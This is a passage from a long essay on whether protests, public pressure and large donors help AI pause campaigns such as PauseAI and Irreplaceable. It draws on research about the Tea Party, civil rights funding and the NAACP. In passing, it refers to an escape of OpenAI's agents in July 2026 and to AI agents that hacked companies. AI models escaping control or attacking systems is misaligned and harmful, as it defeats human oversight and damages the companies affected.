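A skeptic could accept all of this and still expect public campaigning to divide opinion by party. AI may have stayed fairly nonpartisan because few people vote on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 percent named AI among their top two issues. Politicians gain little by fighting over an issue that moves so few votes. If campaigners made AI more important to voters, party leaders would have more reason to take opposite sides, which could polarize opinion.

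But public attention doesn't always divide the parties. Data centers have attracted a lot of attention, yet Quinnipiac's March poll found that Americans opposed having one built in their community by 65 percent to 24 percent, with majorities against it "across the board". A data center affects neighbors of both parties in much the same way, whereas a pause would involve China, treaties and federal power, on which the parties already disagree. Greater attention is therefore more likely to divide them over a pause than over data centers.

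The evidence so far suggests that party leaders are the main cause of division, and that public attention to an issue gives them a motive to divide opinion. AI would probably have become a larger issue even without protesters, because of data centers, fear for jobs and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. By September the heads of the leading labs were publicly arguing about a slowdown, so funders could no longer keep the issue quiet by refusing to pay for marches, but they could still influence who spoke about it. That is a reason to support conservative and religious campaigners as well as PauseAI US, and to be wary of a movement whose spokespeople all come from the left.

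Protests have been too small to test this judgment. A movement with a budget of tens of millions of dollars might behave differently.

A survey experiment could test fairly cheaply whether protest itself or the choice of political allies divides opinion by party. Researchers would describe the same pause proposal to everyone but vary who supported it: nobody in particular, peaceful protesters, a Democratic senator, a Republican senator, or one senator from each party. If the protesters widened the gap between Democratic and Republican participants as much as the Democratic senator did, funders would have good reason to fear protest itself. If only the senators widened it, the choice of allies would matter more. A monthly poll asking the same people the same questions would also show whether the gap grew after large protests or after statements by party leaders.

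An experiment with real organizers would be more convincing. The trial to see whether paid organizers raise turnout would place them in ten of twenty cities. It could also test for polarization if the funder polled Democrats and Republicans in all twenty cities at the end. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point effect on the gap between the parties, the poll would need about 3,100 people from each party in each set of cities, or roughly 12,500 interviews. It would actually need more, because people in the same city tend to resemble one another. A wider gap in the cities with organizers would count against protest. If the gap was the same in both sets, local organizing was probably not dividing people, although national news about a movement could still affect every city.

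## Whether protest and public pressure change law

A protest movement could leave its funders' reputations intact, avoid dividing the parties and still waste their money if it changed no laws. It is hard to tell whether protests change laws because people tend to march when public opinion is already shifting. If 10,000 people march for a law and legislators pass it a year later, the march may have persuaded the legislators, or the shift in opinion may have produced both the march and the law. Comparing towns that had large marches with towns that had none doesn't solve the problem, since the first group probably had more supporters to begin with.

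### Using rain to measure a rally's effect

Rain keeps people home regardless of their politics. Suppose organizers plan rallies in two similar counties with the same chance of rain that day, and it rains in only one. The weather has determined which county gets the bigger rally roughly at random, as a coin toss might assign patients to treatment in a medical trial. If the dry county later votes differently, and the same pattern holds across hundreds of counties, the rallies are the likely cause.

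*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed President Obama's taxes and spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies in 542 counties on April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing income tax. The researchers compared 2,758 counties and classed a county as rainy if it got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day. They adjusted for the usual chance of rain in April, earlier election results, income, unemployment and other local differences.

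Rain cut attendance roughly in half. On average 0.16 percent of a county's population attended, and rain lowered that by 0.082 percentage points. In the House elections of November 2010, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 points higher in dry counties. Dividing the effect on votes by the effect on attendance gives the number of votes per protester:

1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7

The researchers calculate 12.6 extra Republican votes per protester from unrounded numbers. Their separate rough estimate for the whole country, 3.2 million to 5.8 million extra votes, works out to about 7 per protester.

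The Tea Party rallies seem to have worked mainly by creating local groups, rather than by persuading onlookers directly. Many of the groups' founders first met at a protest, and for every 11 additional protesters, the movement gained about one additional local organizer. Dry weather on the day of the 2009 rallies also roughly doubled attendance at the next year's rally. In a survey 18 months later, strong support for the movement was about 6 percentage points higher in districts that had stayed dry, compared with an average of 12 percent.

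Members of Congress changed their behavior too. Representatives from dry districts voted more conservatively in 2010, by about one vote out of the 24 that a conservative group used to score them. Democrats from those districts were about 9 percentage points more likely to retire. This is the best evidence that protest affects lawmaking, but it shows a small shift in votes rather than a change in law. The Tea Party opposed Obama's health care law, and Congress passed it anyway in March 2010. The Republican majority that voters elected that November could block new Democratic laws much more easily than it could repeal old ones.

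The main result held up well to checks. Rain on the day of the rallies didn't predict the 2008 election results, as it would have if the rainy counties had already been less Republican. The estimate of votes per protester is less certain. Its margin of error runs from about 4 to 21 votes, and the calculation assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing attendance. But rain also reduced local newspaper coverage of the movement by 20 to 25 percent that week, so some of the votes attributed to attendance may have come from people who read about a rally.

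### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

In 2020 the political scientist Omar Wasow published a study of Black-led protests in the 1960s, including the 137 violent protests that broke out after Martin Luther King Jr. was assassinated on April 4, 1968. Among counties that were at least 90 percent white, Wasow used rainfall to predict which had violence nearby. He estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic share of the presidential vote there by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points that November. Rain in April before the assassination had no such effect on the vote, and neither did rain later in the month, when there were few protests.

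Ordinary comparisons of similar counties put the loss at less than 2 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Even with a loss of about 2 points, Wasow's simulations suggested that the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, would probably have beaten Richard Nixon without the violence.

Wasow found that Democrats gained about 1.6 points in mostly white counties near a peaceful protest. He got this estimate by comparing counties that were alike in population, race and other respects, rather than by using rain. Some of the counties may already have been moving toward the Democrats for reasons he couldn't measure, which makes this half of the study weaker. PauseAI allows only peaceful and legal protest, so this is the relevant half for it.

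In polls, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent by the middle of 1963, after months of demonstrations. Concern then faded almost as fast as it had risen, but Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson also pushed hard for the law, so its passage can't be credited to the protests alone.

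Harvard political scientist Ryan Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that people should be careful about drawing lessons from the 1960s, because racial politics were different then and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. His research found that violent protest in Los Angeles moved some voters in a liberal direction on education measures, so violence doesn't always backfire.

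### A skeptical review by a PauseAI donor

Dickens (2025) reviewed the research in *Do protests work?* after donating to PauseAI US. He admitted that he would prefer to find that protests work, but he excluded laboratory experiments and studies that showed only a correlation between protest and political change. That left five natural experiments, in which something like the weather made protests larger in some places than others, more or less at random.

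He rejected one of the five, on the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, because its method failed a basic test. Rain in the weeks before the protests also seemed to predict the election result, which it shouldn't if rain affects votes by keeping protesters at home. He had doubts about another, on the 2017 Women's March, because rain hadn't reduced attendance there and the researchers had used a more complicated mixture of weather measures instead. He found the study of the first Earth Day, in 1970, most convincing. Rain on that day, but not on any other day the researchers tested, predicted more birth defects in the same places a decade later, presumably because smaller demonstrations led to weaker support for cutting pollution.

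Dickens combined the Tea Party and Women's March results and estimated that when an additional 1 percent of the population protests, the vote share of the candidates the protest favors rises by about 12 points. Because researchers may not have published studies that found no effect, he added two imaginary ones. The estimate fell to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. He still thought there was a 90 percent chance that protests work in at least some circumstances.

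Dickens was partly checking an earlier review by Social Change Lab, which expressed strong confidence that protests can have large short-term effects but low confidence that they can influence policy, because the evidence was mixed. He did not check the claim about policy because he thought no natural experiment had tested it, although the voting records that Madestam and colleagues studied come close to such a test. Researchers know much more about how protests affect elections than about how they affect laws.

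### From half a million protesters to one thousand

AI protests have been tiny by comparison. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that two people took part in the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. The numbers have since grown quickly.

| Date | PauseAI protest in Britain | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
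| 2023 | First protest, outside Google DeepMind | 2 | Foot |
| Up to spring 2025 | Largest protest by then | fewer than 50 | PauseAI UK |
| February 2026 | London march, held jointly with Pull the Plug | about 300 | PauseAI UK |
| November 21, 2026 | London rally | about 1,000 | Mills |

The last figure, 1,000, is the least certain. Mills does not say who counted the crowd, and PauseAI called the rally its largest to date, so it is safest to treat the figure as an organizer's estimate.

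The average Tea Party rally drew 815 people, slightly fewer than PauseAI's London rally. But hundreds of Tea Party rallies took place on the same day, often in small counties where 815 people were a noticeable share of the population. PauseAI's thousand people were about 0.01 percent of London's population, and the rally would have needed about 14 times as many to match the Tea Party's average share.

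Even if each PauseAI protester had the full effect that the Tea Party study found, the November rally would be worth about 12,600 votes, or fewer than 170 in each of London's 75 parliamentary constituencies. That would change the result only in an extremely close race. The estimate is also generous, because Tea Party supporters could vote Republican, while no major British party is campaigning for a pause. However, the method measures only local differences, so it would miss any effect that a London rally had through the national news.

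The figure for organizers is more encouraging. At the Tea Party's rate, 1,000 protesters would produce about 90 new local organizers, a large gain for a group as small as PauseAI UK. A funder could check this by asking how many people at the November rally were running or helping to run a local group six months later.

Some evidence suggests that politicians notice protests the size of PauseAI's. In *The Political Power of Protest*, Gillion studied civil rights protests from the 1960s to the 1990s and found a small but detectable effect on members of Congress. Protests drew more attention from members if they had more than 100 participants, lasted longer than a day or involved political organizations. PauseAI's recent protests had well over 100 participants. Arrests, injuries and deaths also increased attention, but PauseAI has good reasons to avoid them.

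PauseAI UK believes its protests have been doubling in size about every seven months. At that rate, the February crowd of 300 would have grown to about 730 by late November, so the reported turnout was ahead of the trend. But a British movement would need about 100,000 protesters to match the lower estimate of Tea Party turnout as a share of the national population. If PauseAI UK's protests kept doubling every seven months, they would reach that size in late 2030, which is later than many of its members expect dangerous AI to arrive.

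### How public concern turns into action

The movement has grown fastest after frightening news. In September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days of reports that AI agents had hacked companies and a warning from an Anthropic researcher. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that the researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Miller told Foot that growth had been fairly steady for three years and "then suddenly last week it has all completely changed." Even if everyone at the November rally had signed up in those few days, they would have made up no more than one in twenty of the new supporters.

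This fits what Social Change Lab expects of movements. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), it wrote that movements need shared grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. It argued that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements, as the Chernobyl disaster did for the campaign against nuclear power. People had grievances about AI in 2025, but these were scattered, and most people liked using chatbots too much to be angry.

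The essay is less careful about cause and effect. It claims that the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom facial recognition software had misidentified, helped activists win a ban on the technology in San Francisco. But the city passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

Social Change Lab's main work on the subject is the report *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025). It describes a small movement, concentrated in rich countries and split between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. Civic groups working on AI safety receive less than 0.1 percent of the money that goes into AI worldwide. The report recommends better coordination and more money for organizing the public. It argues that movements "may be particularly well-suited to respond" to AI because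 the technology changes so fast and affects so much (quoted in Transformer). The history of other movements makes this argument reasonable, but nobody had yet measured what AI protests achieve.

Social Change Lab also has a stake in the answer. Its director wrote in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding application, that the group's work had influenced "hundreds of thousands of dollars" of donations to movements. But some of its findings are inconvenient for campaigners. In March 2026 it ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different dangers of AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Other research by the group, described in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most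 likely to make people see AI as a threat.

The trial's result can be consistent with the September surge, even though many people joined after hearing about extinction. A short text about extinction may leave most readers unmoved, while a warning from someone who builds AI may frighten a minority enough to join a campaign. Even tens of thousands of people are well under 0.1% of Britain's population.

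Americans have been slow to commit as well. Supporters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have asked people to pledge to march on Washington. According to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 forum post, only a little over 1,000 people had pledged, fewer than the number working in AI safety.

### What the inside strategy won and lost

AI safety advocates won their first important rules without mass protests. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded it less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

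The European Union's AI Act was a bigger achievement, because it is a law with large fines. Since it passed in 2024, lawmakers have "delayed and slimmed down" its key provisions, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. European companies and the Trump administration had both pressed for relief. The loss is smaller for people worried about extinction, because the delay that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It did not postpone the basic duties of companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, which had taken effect that August.

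Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 to test new models, has fared better. Transformer reported that it hired leading researchers away from AI companies and that other countries set up similar institutes. It also survived a change of government in 2024. But it is not a regulator, and companies choose whether to let it test their models, so it may have lasted partly because it has placed so few burdens on them.

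American states have gone further. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. Both laws passed without a mass movement. Legislators worked with policy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project in California, and Anthropic supported the California bill. A year earlier Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, although polls found that most Californians supported it. Pause campaigners would expect insiders to be able to get disclosure rules, but a tougher bill to fail when the public agrees with it and does little about it.

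Campaigners also argue that rules without an organized public behind them are easy to undo. The executive order and the changes to the AI Act support this argument, but laws with a movement behind them can be weakened too. The climate movement was one of the largest in the world, and Republicans still cut back the clean energy tax credits three years after Congress passed them. The effect of public pressure on companies can also fade. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company agreed to leave it. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

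### Where outside pressure may have made a difference

The most impressive case in the United States is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on July 1, 2025 to remove a proposal from a huge budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The House had passed the bill with the proposal in May, when few voters had heard of the proposal. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the proposal was in it. As opposition grew, Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a milder version with the proposal's sponsor, but she abandoned the deal within about a day, after child safety and other groups objected.

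The sequence suggests that attention mattered, since the proposal did well until people noticed it and then collapsed. But the objectors included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who had their own reasons to protect the states' powers. The lopsided vote also overstates the opposition, because senators had little reason to support a proposal that was clearly about to lose. PauseAI campaigned against the proposal too, but nobody has shown that its work changed a vote. The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

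Opponents of data centers have the best record of winning binding rules through public pressure. Dozens of local governments had temporary bans in force in April 2026, and in November voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Voters decided those measures directly, so there is little doubt about what caused the results. It is less clear that public pressure caused the local bans, because some officials may only have wanted time to rewrite their zoning rules.

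This success is only partly relevant to a pause. A town council can usually refuse a building permit without asking Congress, but the company can then build in the next county. The campaigners are also protecting their own neighborhoods, which is a stronger and more immediate reason to turn up than a risk shared by everyone in the world. They have shown that people will organize against AI projects, but no one has measured any resulting slowdown in the training of frontier models.

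PauseAI's clearest success in Britain involved Google DeepMind, which had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the AI Security Institute access, despite having signed international safety commitments. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter criticizing the company. Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, that autumn. PauseAI UK thinks its letter was at least part of the reason, and the timing fits. But *Time* magazine had reported the earlier failure, the institute had every reason to ask for access itself, and Google may have intended to provide it anyway. Only people inside the company or the institute could say how much the letter mattered.

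PauseAI UK also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent a briefing to every member of Parliament and drafted some of the speeches. ControlAI has recruited more than 100 lawmakers to its campaign on extinction risk. The link between each group's work and what politicians said is fairly clear. Politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction may already be worried, but the groups still had to draft speeches and collect signatures.

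These examples do not show a link to law, because neither a debate nor a signed statement changes it. As of December 2026, according to Mills, officials were still debating where mandatory oversight should begin. Most of the examples are also lobbying. If ControlAI's briefings eventually lead to a law, they will be better evidence for the inside strategy than for marches, even though many people think of ControlAI as a campaign group.

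### Congress and the midterms

The boldest bills in Congress in 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders sponsored to stop data center construction and to ban superintelligence, have not become law yet. If Congress hasn't passed them by early January, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Their prospects will be better then, because Democrats won both houses in November. Transformer judged after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Campaign groups that favor AI safety had done well, and the industry's groups had done poorly. But Transformer thought AI had decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. AI safety may therefore benefit from a victory that Democrats won mostly on other issues.

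Public First, the largest of the safety groups, relied on Anthropic's backing and expensive advertising rather than marches, so the groups' success was not a win for mass mobilization either. The elections do provide some evidence that politicians risk less by opposing the industry than the industry had hoped, which may make legislators more willing to oppose it in 2027.

A new law would need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Democrats can't reach two-thirds alone. Transparency rules might attract enough Republicans, or Trump might accept them as part of a larger bill. A mandatory pause would need far more Republican support than it has had so far.

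### Combining elite work, public pressure and shocks

Lawmakers have not needed a mass movement to pass AI rules so far. Experts and lobbyists were enough to win disclosure and testing requirements, and angry neighbors were enough to stop local construction. No government is known to have halted frontier training by law, so past AI policy doesn't show what a pause would take, though other industries offer some guidance.

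American drug regulation shows how a shock can rescue a reform pursued inside government. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug companies, but by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had badly weakened his bill. Then newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and that one reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the American market. Within three months Congress unanimously passed a law requiring companies to prove their drugs worked before selling them. No mass movement was involved, but Congress already had a bill it could strengthen, and President Kennedy was willing to sign it.

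The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a much milder shock, since nobody is known to have died. The other two conditions were also missing. Congress had no widely supported bill to limit frontier development, and Trump didn't want one. Drafting such a bill is work for insiders, but an organized public could matter most in getting a reluctant president or Congress to accept it.

The campaign against the British slave trade combined public pressure with work in Parliament. Miller told Transformer that it was "a hopeful lesson for us" because abolitionists defeated a practice deeply embedded in the economy. In 1792 they sent Parliament 519 petitions, and the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled the measure. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, after war with France had quieted the popular campaign and abolitionists in Parliament had found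 a cleverer legal approach. Public pressure probably made the cause respectable, but ending the trade took 20 years from the founding of the main campaign committee, and most enslaved people in the British Empire were not freed until the 1830s.

On this evidence, inside work can probably win modest rules for AI, and public attention can help defend them. A pause would cost the industry far more than such rules, and would probably need a prepared proposal, a serious shock and enough organized voters to keep politicians from settling for a voluntary promise. The need for organized voters is the least certain, because a sufficiently terrible accident might persuade governments to act without protesters, as thalidomide did. But in September 2026, a moderate shock and elite support, including calls for a slowdown from the heads of the leading companies, produced only an unenforceable accord.

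## What large grants do to a protest movement

A large grant could pay for the organizers that pause campaigns say they lack, but it could also change what the campaigns ask for. In that case, the campaigns may have benefited from large funders staying away. Most of the research on this problem concerns the US civil rights movement, whose organizations depended heavily on outsiders' money and left detailed records of it.

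### Donors followed the protests

Herbert Haines's 1984 study found that militants had helped moderate civil rights groups raise money. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of his later book, reports that he counted income from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations and government. The moderates' income rose between 1950 and 1970, even as the protests became more disruptive. By 1970, the National Urban League, the group closest to business, received several times as much as any of the others.

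Haines thought disruption had alarmed wealthy people and officials, who then funded the leaders they preferred to deal with. If he was right, larger pause protests might mostly raise money for think tanks and lobbyists, while protest groups stayed short of money. But government and foundation spending on poverty and race was also growing for other reasons in the 1960s, so the rise in those leaders' funding doesn't by itself prove that militancy caused it.

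In 1986, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper records of protests by the Black movement with funding records. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture notes, summarizes their findings. Outside money came after people had mobilized, so donors did not start the movement. Most of the money went to moderate groups, and it declined after 1973, once the disruption had died down. The funding "channeled" organizations in a more moderate direction. But some donors knowingly supported militants, apparently to help rather than tame them, and the funding did not seem to distract the movement from Black Power.

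Donors can steer a movement without attaching conditions to their grants. They prefer groups with accountants, lawyers and a board, and those groups grow faster than the rest. The groups' new employees need regular salaries, which makes a lawsuit more attractive than a sit-in that could end in arrests. Suzanne Staggenborg's research on abortion rights groups, described in the same lecture notes, found that professional staff helped organizations survive hard times but also moved them toward conventional tactics.

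PauseAI has less to lose from this than the militants of the 1960s did, because it already obeys the law and wants to look mainstream. But if civil rights donors paid for a movement that already existed, PauseAI may have to show that it can grow before large donors take an interest.

Early donors also had little reason to expect a new law. According to NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), there was no sign in 1959 that Congress would pass a strong civil rights act, since southern Democrats could kill one in committee or by filibuster. Congress passed one five years later, but a donor who had insisted on a realistic chance of success would have stayed out.

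### How the NAACP's agenda changed

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) spent its early years fighting lynching and mob violence, and only later became famous for its lawsuits against segregated schools. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that its largest donor caused the change. She calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use a group's need for money to shape its agenda. She read the archives of the NAACP and the donor, and classified the subjects discussed at the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence came up more than labor, education or voting in every year until 1931, after which education rose sharply.

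The donor was the Garland Fund, which a young heir named Charles Garland set up in 1922 with an inheritance he hadn't wanted. Garland told its directors not to try to control the groups they supported. The fund's first two grants to the NAACP, totaling $3,365.50, paid to publicize a federal anti-lynching bill. No foundation had supported the NAACP before, and no donor had given it as much as $1,000, because wealthy people considered it too radical.

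In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the fund's only Black director, recommended five ways for the fund to spend money on civil rights. He put the campaign against lynching first and fairer school funding last. But in May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and decided to design projects themselves. That October a committee proposed giving the NAACP about $300,000, mainly for lawsuits. The smallest item in the proposed budget was $10,000 for work on lynching.

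Morris Ernst, one of the directors, then pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a cheaper plan. White stalled but eventually sent a draft, telling Ernst that it followed "the lines which you suggested" and that he had "no pride of authorship". In 1930 the directors voted 6 to 5 to give $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing, under a plan that no longer included the campaign against racial violence.

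Most of the promised money never came because the Depression wiped out much of the value of the fund's investments. In 1933 the directors approved only $10,000, with perhaps another $10,000 later. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's lawyer, decided that this could support only one national campaign and chose education.

The letters are strong evidence that the fund shaped the 1930 plan, but weaker evidence that it set the NAACP's course for decades. The NAACP's 1923 Supreme Court victory, in a case about a mob-dominated trial, had already made lawsuits attractive. The NAACP also kept lobbying for federal anti-lynching bills throughout the 1930s, and the House passed one in 1937. The education campaign left lynching, the most urgent problem for the NAACP's members, unsolved, but it led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Francis thinks that ruling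 would never have happened without the fund.

Farmworkers in California had a similar experience. Francis and a co-author write that the movement's founders lived on monthly dues from field workers and at first refused outside money. Erica Kohl-Arenas, interviewed by the Niskanen Center, found that foundations later repeatedly encouraged the movement to provide services instead of pursuing radical politics.

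A funder can steer a protest movement when it starts writing its own plans instead of choosing among other people's. A call for proposals does this mildly. Coefficient Giving's call on AI governance left out public campaigning, so a protest group that wanted the money would have been tempted to become a different kind of organization.

### Who controls the PauseAI groups

Holly Elmore believes PauseAI US has avoided this danger, and links its varied funding to "maintaining mission control". Her reasoning is sound, because a donor who supplies a tenth of a budget has little leverage. But the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) $200,000 grant in 2026 was almost half of her projected budget, so the group may now be less independent than it was when she wrote that. Her own history is probably better evidence of independence. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she recalls that she had to leave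 her job at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, to pursue PauseAI, and eventually lost the community she loved because of it.

PauseAI, the international body, is the opposite case, with well over half of its income coming from FLI. There is no public evidence that FLI has used this position to change what PauseAI does. When FLI moved from asking for a six-month pause to asking for a ban on superintelligence, PauseAI kept its own demand. PauseAI and PauseAI US have also split publicly, although FLI supports both, and a funder managing the campaign would probably not have wanted that. Da Rui and Fournes tell donors in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that PauseAI US has different leaders and a different approach, and PauseAI has formally withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US.

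Still, FLI and PauseAI want nearly the same thing, so their relationship has never been seriously tested. The Garland Fund and the NAACP also agreed in 1922. Fournes says PauseAI is really building a large group of citizens who understand the danger and would support many good policies, including an international AI agency and systems for verifying a halt. He keeps "pause" as the demand because a movement needs a clear and simple demand. A donor who valued this group but disliked the demand for a pause could offer PauseAI a great deal of money to make one of the other policies its main demand.

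Small donors influence campaigns too. In the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a critic of Elmore's confrontational style says she defends it partly on the grounds that publicly calling people out brings in donations and recruits. If that is true, a group that depends on small gifts rather than a single patron has a financial reason to be angrier than it would otherwise choose to be.

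### Money from people with ties to AI companies

A donor with a stake in Anthropic could soften a campaign without asking for anything. Suppose such a donor pays 60 percent of a group's budget, and the group has to choose between picketing Anthropic and picketing Meta. Its director knows that the grant comes up for renewal in the spring and that Meta is also a good target. The director may choose Meta without noticing that this is a concession to the donor.

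Funders' good intentions do little to prevent this. The Garland Fund's directors were radicals who admired the NAACP, and the fund's founder had told them to leave grantees alone. Dustin Moskovitz has acknowledged that his funding decisions had an unintended chilling effect.

Public First, a political network with significant backing from Anthropic, shows that an AI company's money can pay for advocacy that much of the industry dislikes. But Anthropic and the network both want stronger safeguards. No one has yet seen what happens when a group with that kind of backing demands something Anthropic opposes.

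A conflicted donor could probably fund a pause campaign without weakening it, but only by giving up the power to punish it. The donor would have to pay several years' money at the start and leave any later decision to people with no stake in the companies. The campaign could also announce how it picks targets, for example by always protesting at whichever company has released the most capable model. An exception for the donor's company would then be obvious. Humans in Control's rule against money from the founders and top executives of leading AI companies is simpler, but it means giving up much more funding.

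### Irreplaceable and the astroturfing charge

Irreplaceable launched on August 28, 2026, to demand a freeze on AI development. Six days later, in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, Wise (2026) reported for the cryptocurrency news outlet Protos that the group was offering organizers $2,000 a week to work on an "ostensibly grassroots" campaign. Each organizer would coordinate about a dozen campuses, look for political partners and run a program for online creators. The group wanted students to walk out of more than 100 colleges in October. Wise quoted a skeptic who called the effort astroturfing.

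The accusation was strongest on secrecy. Irreplaceable's website mentioned an education fund and an action fund but named no donors. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also worked at the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship had said Irreplaceable originated there. If so, money from established AI safety donors may already have helped start a pause campaign, though outsiders cannot check this without a list of donors. The article also dwelt on Sam Bankman-Fried's crimes, but the only connection it drew between them and Irreplaceable was effective altruism.

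Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* describes the group as a movement to let "the people", rather than technology executives, decide the future of AI. It lists 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and Humans in Control. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national unions founded the group. Many of the partners have their own members, which a fake movement would lack, although lending a name to a website takes very little effort.

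The October 20 walkout was modest. KQED reported protests in 50 cities and campuses, about half the number of colleges the group had hoped for, and counted roughly two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Dozens of students joined at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026). The number of organizers Irreplaceable hired is not public. If each organizer covered a dozen colleges, reaching 100 colleges would take nine organizers. At $2,000 a week each for seven weeks, they would cost $126,000, or about $2,500 for each of the 50 places.

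The students had their own reasons for coming. One about to graduate worried that AI would replace entry-level coding jobs, and another complained that classmates could no longer write a basic essay. A sign in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers." Irreplaceable's page had quoted AI researchers on the danger of human extinction. If a donor was paying to manufacture that message, the protesters weren't repeating it closely. This makes the walkout look more like a real protest, but it also suggests that a donor who cares only about extinction can't buy a movement with the same focus.

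Paying organizers is normal. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, one of the most militant civil rights groups, paid its field organizers about $10 a week, or roughly $110 in today's money. Pay of $2,000 a week, equivalent to $104,000 a year, is easier to mock, but in both cases the organizer is paid to find people and ask them to act, and those people can refuse. Astroturfing means paying for the appearance of support, as when a campaign hires a crowd or pays people to post its message as their own opinion. Irreplaceable's program for online creators could be astroturfing if it paid them and they hid the payment, though Wise offered no evidence that this had happened.

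Groups on the right face the same charge. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a fiercely partisan article, calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists built to infiltrate the conservative movement. Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry, answers the broader conspiracy theory by pointing to Jacob Coxon's message on leaving Anthropic, which drew more than 100 million views in a day. It argues that the AI industry would have a much better image if money could buy that kind of attention.

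### Too little money, or one large patron

Lack of money causes problems beyond the timidity that Vael Gates sees in grassroots groups. In 2026 Fournes wrote that a single significant donation would keep PauseAI going for two more months, and that the group would go back to relying on volunteers if the money nearly ran out. Two months would cost $50,000 at the smallest budget PauseAI had proposed. When leaders have to plan two months at a time, they can't promise an organizer a job for a year.

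A poor group is also easier for a donor to control. Francis expects donors to have the most influence when an organization is young, funders are scarce and its finances are unstable, which is a fair description of PauseAI. A group with a year's reserves can turn down a grant with bad conditions, but one with only enough money for six weeks probably can't. The danger of donor control is therefore a much better argument for funding pause campaigns from several sources than for giving them nothing.

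Refusing large gifts would be costly. PauseAI's donors other than FLI gave about €292,000 up to December 2025. If PauseAI had capped each donor at a third of its income, it could have accepted only €146,000 from FLI instead of €423,000, and its total would have fallen 39 percent, from €715,000 to €438,000. PauseAI already struggles to pay its staff, so that is probably too much to give up for protection against interference that nobody has observed.

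### Ways to protect a campaign's independence

Several donors can put their money into a pooled fund and let a committee choose the grants, so that no donor can threaten a particular group. In 1962 the Taconic, Field and Stern foundations did this for the Voter Education Project, which passed their money to civil rights groups that registered Black voters in the South. A pooled fund can still have an agenda. The Kennedy administration had encouraged the project partly because it hoped activists would give up confrontations such as the Freedom Rides, which challenged segregation on interstate buses, though registering voters in Mississippi turned out to be just as confrontational. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a somewhat similar structure, with panels that change from round to round, but most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn. Pooling can also concentrate risk. In 2024, a refusal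 by one of the fund's panels nearly closed PauseAI US.

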